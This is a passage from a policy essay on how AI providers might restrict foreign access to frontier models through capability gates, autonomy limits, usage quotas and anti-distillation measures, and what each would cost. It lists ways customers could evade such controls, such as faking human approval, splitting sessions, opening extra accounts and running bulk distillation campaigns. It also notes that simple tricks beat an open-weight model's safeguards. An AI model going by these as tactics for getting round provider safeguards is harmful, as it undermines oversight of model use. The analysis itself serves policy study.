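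A visible gate removes this uncertainty but still sends some safety research to an older model. Anthropic could argue that slowing less careful rivals justifies this. Independent audits of what the classifiers catch would help under either design. Fable 5 recommended such audits when the essay's author asked it about the policy, but it had first read several articles about the controversy, and its answer may have come from them.

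The case for visible limits is even stronger for a tier aimed at foreign countries. A ministry that suspects a foreign model was designed to do poor work on one subject has little reason to trust it with tax software or a power grid. Foreign customers might also find it harder to get errors fixed. Many of the people who forced Anthropic's reversal were prominent Americans who used the product, and they would have had less reason to complain about limits that applied only abroad.

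### A fallback is a delay for selected tasks

When Fable 5 passes a request to Opus 4.8, the user gets an answer from a model that was recently Anthropic's best widely available one. The fallback therefore works like a delay in access that applies only to flagged tasks. It slows a laboratory more when the gate covers more of its work and when the older model is much worse at that work.

The bottleneck formula from the section on research uplift can show both effects. As before, *a* is the share of research time that AI can speed up, and *u* is the factor by which the full model does so. Let *s* be the share of that AI-assisted work which the gate covers, and *v* the speed-up from the fallback model. For a project that would take *L* months without AI,

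extra time = *L* × *a* × *s* × (1/*v* − 1/*u*)

This example uses the same invented laboratory as before, with *L* = 12, *a* = 0.5 and *u* = 4, whose project takes 7.5 months with full access. The 3% and 30% in the table below come from the two guesses about Anthropic's traffic, though traffic is only a rough guide to time.

| Share of AI-assisted work the gate covers | Fallback speeds work up 3 times | Fallback speeds work up 2 times | Fallback gives no help |
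|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Half a day | 1 to 2 days | 4 days |
| 30% | 5 days | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| All of it | 2 weeks | 6 to 7 weeks | 4.5 months |

If the gate covers 3% of the work, even a useless fallback model would delay the project by only four days. The gate begins to matter if it covers roughly a third of the work and the fallback is clearly worse.

An Anthropic executive told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher at launch than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. The gap can be much smaller on a given task. The reader whose mathematics question went to Opus 4.8 found the work so good that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

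The gap also changes with every release. If the provider keeps the same fallback model while its best model improves, the restriction gets tighter each time, as it would if the provider offered one old model and no upgrades. If the provider moves the fallback up, the recipient follows some months behind. Anthropic has begun to move its fallback up, since Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8. A restriction of this kind can't set a laboratory back more than an equally long delay on the whole model would, and that setback was already shorter than the delay itself.

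The formula may understate the effect on a newcomer. It assumes that the laboratory's engineers can do the restricted work without AI, only more slowly. A team that has never linked thousands of chips for a training run might get stuck at that step, and the rest of its project would have to wait. The leading foreign laboratories have already trained large models and employ people who know how. So restricting AI help with distributed training probably hinders a country's first attempt at a frontier model more than it hinders the provider's closest rivals, whom the provider most wants to slow.

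### Most AI research looks like ordinary programming

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives four examples of how its staff used Mythos 5. They used it to investigate a new way to steer a model's behaviour, translate prompts for safety tests, add an option to two coding tools, and make a testing system more reliable. None of these tasks is on the old or new list of restricted tasks. Anthropic chose the examples and is unlikely to have published its most valuable ones, but they fit the evidence that AI has sped up its research mostly by making engineering faster.

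A foreign laboratory could get the same sort of help from Fable 5 without a notice appearing, because most of the laboratory's requests look like any other user's. For example, a publisher removing duplicate articles from its archive needs much the same program as a laboratory removing duplicate pages from its training data, and the request often doesn't indicate which one is asking.

A provider could restrict more requests to catch more of this work, but rival laboratories account for little of its business. Suppose that one coding request in a thousand comes from a laboratory it wants to slow, and that a classifier catches 90% of these requests and wrongly flags 1% of all others. That would be a good result given how similar the requests are. Out of 100,000 requests, the classifier would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about eleven ordinary requests would go to the older model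 for each one from a laboratory.

Information about the customer would help more than better analysis of the request. Anthropic already considers "account trust signals" when it tunes the classifiers on its Opus models, though it doesn't explain what those signals are. A provider could restrict a wide range of requests from known AI laboratories and a narrower range from hospitals. But a laboratory could again get round this by using a subsidiary.

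### A weaker coding model

Alternatively, the provider could give the recipient a model that is worse at all programming, either by sending every programming request to an older model or by training a version with less practice in programming. The provider would not need to distinguish AI research from other programming, and nobody could get round the restriction by describing the work differently.

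Giving a laboratory only a weaker model would slow it more than the narrow gate would. If all the laboratory's AI-assisted work is programming, and the weaker model doubles programming speed where the full model would quadruple it, the project takes six to seven weeks longer. Under the same assumptions, the narrow gate delays the project by between one day and two weeks. The delay from the weaker model is therefore roughly 3 to 33 times as long.

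But a weaker coding model affects far more customers. If a third of all traffic is programming (an invented figure), it affects about 1,100 times as much traffic as the 0.03% that Anthropic expected its gate to affect. Suppose full access brings a country $30 million a year more than the best substitute would, and $12 million of this comes from programming. A model half as useful for programming would cost the country $6 million a year, leaving 80% of the value. A gate that halved the value of 0.03% of use would cost it about $4,500 a year.

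The real loss could be larger than 20%, because models also write programs to do other tasks. For example, an assistant may write a short program to analyse a hospital's waiting times or a set of scientific data. Large programming jobs are also among the most valuable things a frontier model can do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations (moves of a program to a new language or system) that would otherwise have been infeasible. Governments with decades-old tax and benefits systems would want this help. If the weaker model is no better at programming than the free alternatives, the recipient will write its software with those instead, and the provider will lose the sale without gaining any further delay.

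Blocking only a narrow set of AI development tasks takes away much less ordinary coding help per day of delay than offering a weaker coding model. But it can't produce a long delay. A provider that needed several months would have to keep blocking more tasks until its model was close to the weaker one.

Ordinary businesses are also moving towards the tasks already on the list. Ready points out that five years ago new companies wrote database queries and connections between programs, while today they often train and run their own models. If some of them soon need to train on hundreds of chips, a restriction on help with distributed training will affect them too. To spare them, the provider will have to keep narrowing its definition of frontier work, and each time it does, laboratories just behind the frontier will get the same help.

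## What do limits on autonomous work withhold?

Under a limit on autonomous work, a recipient can still ask the newest model anything, but a person must take part in more of the work that follows. The limit would hinder an AI laboratory most when it wants to run long series of experiments overnight, while a student with an AI tutor would not notice it. But a provider can enforce most such limits only inside its own products, and a laboratory that buys direct access to the model can write software to bypass them. No study has measured how much AI research would slow down if laboratories couldn't do this.

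### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it can't open a file or run a program, and it keeps no memory of the last request. Programmers call the software that supplies these abilities a harness.

The harness in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, collects the instructions, the relevant files and the conversation so far, adds a list of tools, and sends all of it to the model (VS Code team, 2026). If the model replies with an instruction to run a program's tests, the harness runs them, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool. When the text gets too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces the earlier rounds with a summary, which serves as the agent's memory.

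A single request can lead to a lot of work. In about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average request led to about ten actions and some led to more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

A harness can also run many loops at once, because each call to the model is separate, and it can have copies of the model check each other's work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate a large program this way. One copy wrote each piece, two others looked for bugs in it, and a fourth fixed them.

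Much of an agent's autonomy comes from its harness, so *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper published by GovAI, proposes scoring autonomy by reading the harness code without running the agent. Customers can write that code themselves, which makes it harder for a provider to limit autonomy.

### Four limits and how to get round them

| Limit | Where the provider can enforce it | How a recipient could get round it |
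|---|---|---|
| Session length | In its own agent product | Save a summary and start a new session |
| Number of parallel copies | In its product, and in the API by counting simultaneous requests | Open more accounts |
| Access to tools | In its product, and for tools that run on its own computers | Run the tools on its own computers |
| Human approval at set steps | In its product | Have a program approve every step |

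The provider knows much less about what happens outside its own product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company has "no reliable way" to tell which API requests belong to the same session. The company therefore can't reliably time those sessions or cut them off.

Even in Claude Code, a time limit would have to be quite short to matter. In January 2026 the median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Agents can work for longer now, but a harness can get around a limit by dividing a long job into short ones.

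A tool restriction has a similar weakness. The provider could reject any API request that includes a list of tools, but the customer could still ask the model to write the next command as ordinary text, which the harness would then run.

Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. Users can switch this off, and Anthropic found that new users switched it off completely in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. A provider could remove that option from a foreign tier. In the API, the provider would have to guess whether a person was involved. Anthropic had Claude judge this for a sample of API traffic. When Claude found no person involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. A laboratory subject to an approval rule would also have a reason to fake a human supervisor, which the customers in that sample did not.

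Rebuilding the harness doesn't seem to reduce performance much. GitHub compared its Copilot coding agent's harness with the model makers' own, running the same models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Copilot's harness did as well or better on both tasks completed and cost. GitHub sells Copilot and has far more engineers than most customers, but a serious AI laboratory should be able to do the same, though a smaller firm would find it harder. Sumner says that without Claude Code, keeping 64 copies of Claude at work would have required writing a new harness. A limit that applies only to the product could therefore stop a small software company but barely affect a rival laboratory, the opposite of what the provider wants.

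To enforce the limits, the provider could refuse to sell API access in the restricted tier and offer only its own applications. But then a hospital couldn't build the model into its records system, and a bank couldn't have it sort incoming letters. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that businesses handed over whole tasks in 77% of their API use, compared with about half of use in its chat application. Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use had grown slightly in both by February, so the 77% share may now be a bit lower. Many of these jobs are probably simple, with one call to the model for each letter or invoice. Such jobs aren't autonomous research, but they also run without a person approving each step, and a research agent's work also reaches the provider as a series of single calls.

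The provider could also slow down the API. If it waited 30 seconds before each answer, someone asking for advice would lose half a minute, while an agent making 1,000 calls in a row would lose more than eight hours. The provider would also have to cap simultaneous requests, or the customer could make up the time by running more copies of the agent. No harness can avoid such a pause, but it would delay a hospital's agents as much as a laboratory's.

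### Experiments that run overnight

Even if the limits held, a researcher could still ask the model to explain a paper, suggest an experiment or correct a short piece of code. The researcher already reads each answer before acting on it, so an approval rule would not affect these uses.

To run an experiment, someone has to prepare the data, start the run, notice a crash, fix its cause, read the result and decide what to try next. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this for days with human help only on logistics, although they made poor choices about what to try.

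Suppose an experiment takes four hours and its result determines the next one. An unattended agent can run six a day. If a person who works from nine to five must approve each new experiment, the laboratory can start them only at nine, one and five, so it runs three a day. The chips then sit idle from nine in the evening until nine the next morning.

A laboratory could reduce that loss by paying people to approve experiments at night. It could also prepare a batch of experiments that don't depend on each other and have someone approve them all before going home. Batching would suit a laboratory short of chips, which usually has more experiments waiting than it can run. Large training runs lose little in any case, because a one-night wait hardly matters to a run that takes three weeks. The limit most hinders long chains of small experiments in which each result changes the next step.

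Usage data suggest that a cap on parallel copies would affect AI companies much more than ordinary businesses. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of OpenAI's Codex in one week of June. Among business users outside OpenAI, 67.4% never had two agents working at once. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point. A cap of one would have affected about nine in ten users at OpenAI and a third of those at other organisations. The OpenAI figures include lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers, and staff there face no limit on how much AI they use.

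The top 1% of users at OpenAI had agents working for about 71 hours a day per user, the equivalent of three copies running around the clock. The median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours a day. Researchers have increased their use the most. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median researcher there produced 56 times as much AI output in June as in the previous November. This increase is a poor guide to research speed because it measures the amount of text produced and partly reflects a switch from chat to agents, which write much more.

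A cap on the number of actions per request would also affect experts more than beginners. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, a request from an expert led to about 12 actions and one from a novice to about five. A cap of five would barely affect the typical novice, but it would interrupt a typical expert's request more than once, whether the expert was an AI researcher or an engineer at a bank.

Direct comparisons of supervised and autonomous work are scarce. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that compared similar tasks on two products from the AI search company Perplexity. People finished faster with the more autonomous product and attempted a wider range of tasks. Johnston and colleagues also cite research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out an unbroken chain of steps. Both findings suggest that interruptions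 reduce productivity, but neither study was about AI research. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from interrupting Claude Code 5.4 times a session to 3.3 times, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models improved during those months, so staff may have interrupted Claude Code less because it succeeded more often.

Any estimate of an autonomy limit's effect on AI research is a guess until someone compares researchers who must approve each step with researchers who use the same model without having to. If an approval rule halved the speed-up on AI-assisted work, it would delay the hypothetical laboratory in the earlier examples by six to seven weeks, as much as the weaker coding model did.

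A fixed limit should withhold more as agents improve. In early 2026 Anthropic thought its models could handle more independence than users were giving them, so a limit set at the level of normal use would have withheld little then. With time horizons doubling every few months, the same limit would soon stop agents partway through work they could finish.

### Rewriting a program in 11 days

Some ordinary commercial projects use autonomy as heavily as any AI laboratory. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and until May 2026 it was written mostly in a language called Zig. Its creator, Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that were making Bun crash. He estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines by hand, and the team would never have done it. Claude did it in 11 days, for about $165,000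 at normal API prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5, so few customers could have matched this at the time.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days but did not approve their steps. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions for all the copies instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, the copies kept undoing each other's work until Sumner added a rule about which commands they could use. Sumner relied on the reviewing copies and a set of tests with more than a million checks to catch errors in the code.

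The four limits would have affected this project very differently:

| Limit | Effect on the Bun rewrite |
|---|---|
| Sessions of at most an hour | Probably small, because the harness had already divided the work into files and groups of errors |
| One copy at a time | Up to 704 days in place of 11, since as many as 64 copies ran at once |
| No command line | No way for the agents to compile or test the code |
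| A person approves each saved set of changes | About 540 hours of reviewing, at five minutes for each of 6,502 sets |

In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 sets of changes, or one every five seconds, so no reviewer could have kept up. But 540 hours is about 14 working weeks for one person, compared with three years of engineers' time to do the job by hand. Even a strict approval rule would have preserved most of the labour saving, though the project would have taken months.

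GitHub came close to working under such a rule when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size, more than 800,000 lines of Rust, was not affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the job took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of Toub's time. Toub thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that go through tests and human review before joining the program.

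That is about nine pull requests a week, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. A tier that required a person to approve every pull request would have let GitHub work almost as before. Many careful companies already have such a rule. Microsoft says that its .NET team, which maintains widely used programming software, received 878 pull requests from a coding agent over ten months and accepted 535 of them. But an AI laboratory could work the same way, approving a week's experiments or a new piece of training software at a time, and lose just as little.

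To slow the laboratory, a provider would have to demand approval much more often, which would delay commercial software rewrites too. These are no longer rare. Engineer's Codex also lists rewrites of Shopify's mobile apps and the website of the social network X, and says the work suits agents because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do.

### Tutoring, drafting and other work with a person present

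Many valuable uses would remain possible under even a strict limit. Tutoring, for example, already involves the student at every step, because the tutor has to wait for the student's answer before going on. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself in different kinds of work. Translation, calculations and answers to questions scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. The most common products of conversations in its chat application and its office agent, Cowork, were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and personal guidance (11%).

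Users can also draft text under a limit on autonomous work, but it takes more of their time. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds in those two applications, compared with a single request in Claude Code. Some of the extra rounds may have improved the writing.

Removing some tools, such as browser control, might do ordinary users little harm. *EverydayBench* (2026) gave Codex 25 everyday tasks, such as finding the right import tariff for a product. It completed 32% of them satisfactorily both with web search alone and with full control of a browser, though a sample this small could easily hide a modest difference. Withholding browser control wouldn't slow a laboratory much either, since machine-learning experiments need a command line far more than a browser.

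A limit on agents would affect only about one in six of OpenAI's business users, but most of the text they generate with its tools. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of these users had used Codex, OpenAI's agent, in the previous four weeks, yet it produced 63.3% of the text that business users got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Text is a crude measure of value, but Anthropic found that more valuable work tends to use more of it. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so the same limit would withhold more economic value each year as businesses learn to delegate.

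## What do rate limits and usage quotas withhold?

A cap on a whole country's use of a model mostly restricts ordinary users, because an AI laboratory accounts for a small share of that use and would probably be the last to cut back. A cap on the laboratory itself could slow its research while barely affecting anyone else, but the provider has to identify the laboratory's accounts, which is hard. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, yet in three months of 2026 it traced 151 million exchanges with Claude to one of them.

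Customers can often get around limits on autonomous work by writing their own software. Quotas have one advantage over these limits, which is that every call to the model uses up some of a laboratory's allowance, no matter how the laboratory divides a job into sessions and copies.

### Tokens as labour

An agent has to produce tokens to write a program or plan an experiment, so a cap on tokens limits how much AI labour a recipient can use. A day of agent work costs very roughly $200, judging by OpenAI's figures from 2026. Its median researcher used more than $600 of output a day, and its research organisation got 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. At that rate, $10,000 a month pays for 50 days of agent work, enough to keep two or three agents busy through the working week.

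A rate limit caps output per minute or hour, and so limits how many agents can work at once. If each agent writes 3,000 tokens a minute, a limit of 30,000 tokens a minute lets ten agents run. Running nonstop, those ten would write about 43 million tokens a day. A quota of 43 million tokens a month would let the same ten agents work for only one day, though the laboratory could choose which day.

A fixed quota soon goes out of date. The median OpenAI researcher's output grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, so a cap at the November level would have withheld 98% of what that researcher was using by June. Newer models may also need more or fewer tokens for the same job. OpenAI warns that its Astra model can use up a customer's allowance faster than GPT-5.6 Sol did (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

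### Who loses under a national cap?

Suppose a country uses 1,000 units of output a month, and its only AI laboratory uses 20 of them. The provider wants to halve the laboratory's use.

| Policy | Laboratory gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 980 |
| National cap of 500, with equal percentage cuts | 10 | 490 |
| National cap of 500, with the laboratory served first | 20 | 480 |
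| Cap of 10 on the laboratory alone | 10 | 980 |

Cutting everyone's use by the same percentage achieves the aim, but ordinary users together lose 49 units for every unit the laboratory loses. If the government serves the laboratory first, the laboratory's research does not slow, and everyone else loses 51% of their use. To halve the laboratory's use, the provider would then have to lower the national cap to 10 units, leaving nothing for hospitals, schools or businesses.

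A government that considers its AI laboratory a strategic asset would have good reason to put it first. A government with no such preference might get the same result by auctioning the 500 units, because a laboratory that spends heavily on chips and salaries can outbid a school.

The economic loss would be smaller than 51%, since people give up their least valuable uses first. If the benefit grows with the square root of use, cutting ordinary users from 980 units to 480 reduces their benefit by 30%, which is still a large loss for a limit that produces no slowdown.

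Under a cap of 10, the laboratory would also ration the frontier model, perhaps keeping it for the hardest problems and giving routine work to a cheaper model. If halving its output cut the speed-up on AI-assisted work from 4 to 3, the laboratory in the earlier examples would finish its project two weeks later. If the speed-up fell to 2, the delay would be six to seven weeks. The relation between quantity and speed-up is unknown, but it must level off at some point, because a laboratory can use only so many agents before it runs out of chips or its researchers' attention.

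### Caps on people and organisations

Providers already cap individual usage. OpenAI's $200 subscription, for instance, allows 20 times as much use as its Plus plan. Such caps do little to limit a laboratory, because it can buy more subscriptions. The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams.

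A cap on the whole organisation avoids this problem. It also seems suited to limiting research, which uses a lot of output per person. A laboratory with 500 researchers, each using $600 of output a day, would use $300,000 in total. A company with 10,000 employees would reach the same total if each used $30. A limit of, say, $100 a day per employee would cut the laboratory's use by five-sixths and would not affect the company.

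But some commercial software work uses more per person than the median OpenAI researcher does. The translation of Bun cost about $165,000 over 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is $15,000 a day, or 25 times what the median researcher used. GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software cost roughly $1,650 per working day, most of it under one engineer's direction. A daily limit on each person's usage would have stopped both projects.

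An annual limit for the whole organisation works better. A software company with 50 developers that commissions one job the size of the Bun rewrite each year spends $3,300 per developer on it, while an OpenAI researcher uses about $150,000. So research seems to need more output per person over a full year, at least compared with companies that rewrite a large program only occasionally. This difference may not last, because a software company that keeps agents working every day will have usage per developer closer to a laboratory's.

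This test doesn't work for companies that build a model into their own products. If a firm with 20 employees runs a chatbot for a million people, and each person's questions cost one cent a day, the firm would use $10,000 of output a day. That is $500 per employee, close to the figure for OpenAI's researchers. Large companies create the opposite problem. Alibaba sells goods online and also builds AI models, so a generous allowance for its shops could supply its laboratory, much as a national allowance could.

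So a provider would do better to set quotas according to what an organisation does, and to investigate unusual volume. The three agencies similarly advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with the throughput of a whole enterprise.

### How distillation works

Quotas matter most for distillation, because it takes many answers. A laboratory sends prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the replies, and trains its own model (the student) to predict them token by token. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015 and tested on image and speech recognition, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the possible answers. Language model developers now usually work from the teacher's text alone, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese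 LLMs?* suggests describing this as training on synthetic data.

A student model learns more from a teacher model's output if it includes the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the answer. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning for customers, which makes each exchange less useful for copying the model. A laboratory can also have the teacher write thousands of practice problems, or grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. AI companies, including Anthropic, also use their own large models in these ways to train small, cheap ones.

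A single prompt from a distillation campaign can look ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the campaigns became recognisable because coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A strict quota would force the laboratory behind a campaign to spread its requests more thinly, which might make the pattern harder to see.

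### 151 million exchanges

In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
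|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic's estimate for Alibaba had grown quickly. In June the company told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Either the campaign expanded over the summer or Anthropic got better at tracing accounts to their owner, and probably both.

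Not all of these exchanges became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, keeping at least some for training. Alibaba also had Claude help with its training infrastructure and research on model architecture, which is ordinary research uplift. However, Anthropic's count leaves out any campaigns it didn't detect.

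Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The three US agencies name six Chinese companies and say that billions of tokens have been taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

A per-user quota low enough to hinder Alibaba's campaign would also interrupt some busy programmers. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. No one types that many questions in a day, but a coding agent takes about ten actions per request, so a developer who made 85 requests in a day could match that number if each action counted as an exchange.

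A national cap would do worse. If ten million people in a country each made five requests a day, they would make 4.6 billion over the same three months. Alibaba's 151 million would be about 3% of that, a share the government could easily reserve for a favoured company.

A cap that applied only to the laboratory would slow its data collection if the provider could enforce it. Capped at 100,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek would have needed four months to collect what it gathered in two weeks. By then a better teacher model might be available, and laboratories seem to want the newest one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

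But laboratories can reuse saved answers, so once a laboratory has enough, imposing a quota doesn't remove the benefit. Laboratories can also get answers second-hand. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, which a limit on SenseTime's own use would not have prevented. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation gave significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A quota meant to prevent distillation would have to be far below the volumes in the table, perhaps so low that the laboratory could do little else with the model.

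The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The provider would then not need to set a numerical limit, but this approach resembles the hidden limit on AI development that Anthropic withdrew in June, and it would give honest heavy users the same reason to distrust their results.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The three agencies take the strongest position, calling distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. Anthropic wrote more cautiously in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The best evidence for this view is the companies' persistence. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group, which it is unlikely to have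 done if the data were of little use.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that such data gives a model a good start in learning to reason, but argues that it is not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing it would not greatly hamper the laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Alibaba is one of those large companies, yet by Anthropic's count it distilled more than anyone, though it may have done so because copying was cheaper than the alternatives.

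The argument sharpened in July over Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model at the time. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Claude Fable 5. In a commentary for China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu (2026) replied that copying could not explain K3's performance. Hu pointed to Moonshot's published technical report and said that changes to the model's architecture made its training scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor's. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers noted that the American officials had shown no evidence.

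The dates support Moonshot on the larger point. Excluding the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four weeks when Kratsios spoke, which is very little time to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around its answers but enough to collect data for the last stages of training. In September the agencies repeated that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. A model can benefit from both a new architecture and answers copied from another model.

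Both sides' evidence is weak. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so the agencies must mean later versions of R1 and V3 or have made a mistake. Anthropic has long campaigned for export controls on chips and uses distillation as an argument for them. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng called distillation a common industry technique. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime.

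Measuring how much distillation matters would require training the same model with and without answers from American models. Until a laboratory publishes such a comparison for a leading Chinese model, the most plausible view is that distillation saves followers time in the later stages of training but explains little of their work on architecture and pretraining. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) still gives distillation priority over other American contributions, such as smuggled chips, because it is plausibly significant and comparatively easy to fix. It may be getting harder to fix, however, because open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, as Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today*, and a provider can't put a quota on those.

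### Price and scarce chips

Foreign customers can be denied access to a model because the provider lacks computing capacity, even without a policy to restrict them. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra exceeded its capacity. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI chose this plan because it put the most strain on the company's systems, and that existing subscribers could continue. OpenAI had also paused sign-ups for its $20 plan in November 2023. The 2026 shortage occurred even though OpenAI's computing capacity had grown more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that European customers faced a further obstacle because OpenAI offered no option to keep Astra's data within the EU.

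In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects such shortages to get worse. Copying an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could be serving someone else. The best available model has also tended to get more expensive, even though any given level of ability gets cheaper with time. Leicht thinks the US government might respond by giving American companies first claim on the output, as a recent proposal would have done for American AI chips. Foreigners' quota would then be whatever was left over, which would be smallest when demand was highest.

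High prices ration output much as the auction in the invented country does. If the price of a day of an agent's work doubles from $200 to $400, a laboratory that values it at $1,000 will keep buying, while a school that values it at $250 will stop. A surcharge on foreign customers would bring the provider some revenue, but it would be a poor way to slow research because schools and small businesses would stop buying before laboratories did.

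Scarcity also reduces how much a deliberate quota withholds. If the laboratory in the example wants 20 units but can find only 12 for sale, a cap of 15 withholds nothing and a cap of 10 withholds two units. When the provider opens a new data centre and the shortage ends, the same cap of 10 withholds ten units.

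## What can a recipient use instead of the restricted service?

A restriction slows a recipient only to the extent that the restricted service is better than the recipient's best substitute. A quota on a hosted model, for instance, does not limit a model the recipient runs on its own chips. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks, and probably further behind on the long tasks that matter most to an AI laboratory. A recipient may also be able to buy from a rival provider, build its own model or get access through somebody else.

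### When the free model is better

Suppose a provider sells each new model abroad after a delay of *D* months, and the best open-weight model is *G* months behind the best model on sale. The recipient uses whichever is better, so its lag is the smaller of the two numbers:

| Delay | Lag if the open-weight gap is 3 months | Lag if the gap is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
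| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 8 months |

If downloadable models trail the restricted ones by three months, a six-month delay slows the recipient's research hardly more than a three-month delay would. The delayed access is also worth almost nothing to the recipient, who can download a better model by the time each restricted one arrives. The provider loses sales and goodwill for the extra three months and gains almost no further slowdown.

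Project Glasswing shows how soon a substitute can appear. About five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. A year-long restriction on Anthropic's model would have achieved much less in its last seven months than in its first five.

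A laboratory whose request triggers a capability gate can send that request to an open-weight model instead. It then loses only the difference in capability between the full model and whichever is better, the provider's fallback or the open-weight model. A recipient can also avoid an autonomy limit by switching to another developer's model, because the provider can't limit how long that model works.

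How much a provider can gain therefore depends on *G*. On METR's trend, a substitute three months behind the best public model can handle tasks a little over half as long as that model can, and one eight months behind can handle tasks only about a fifth as long.

### Three months or eight?

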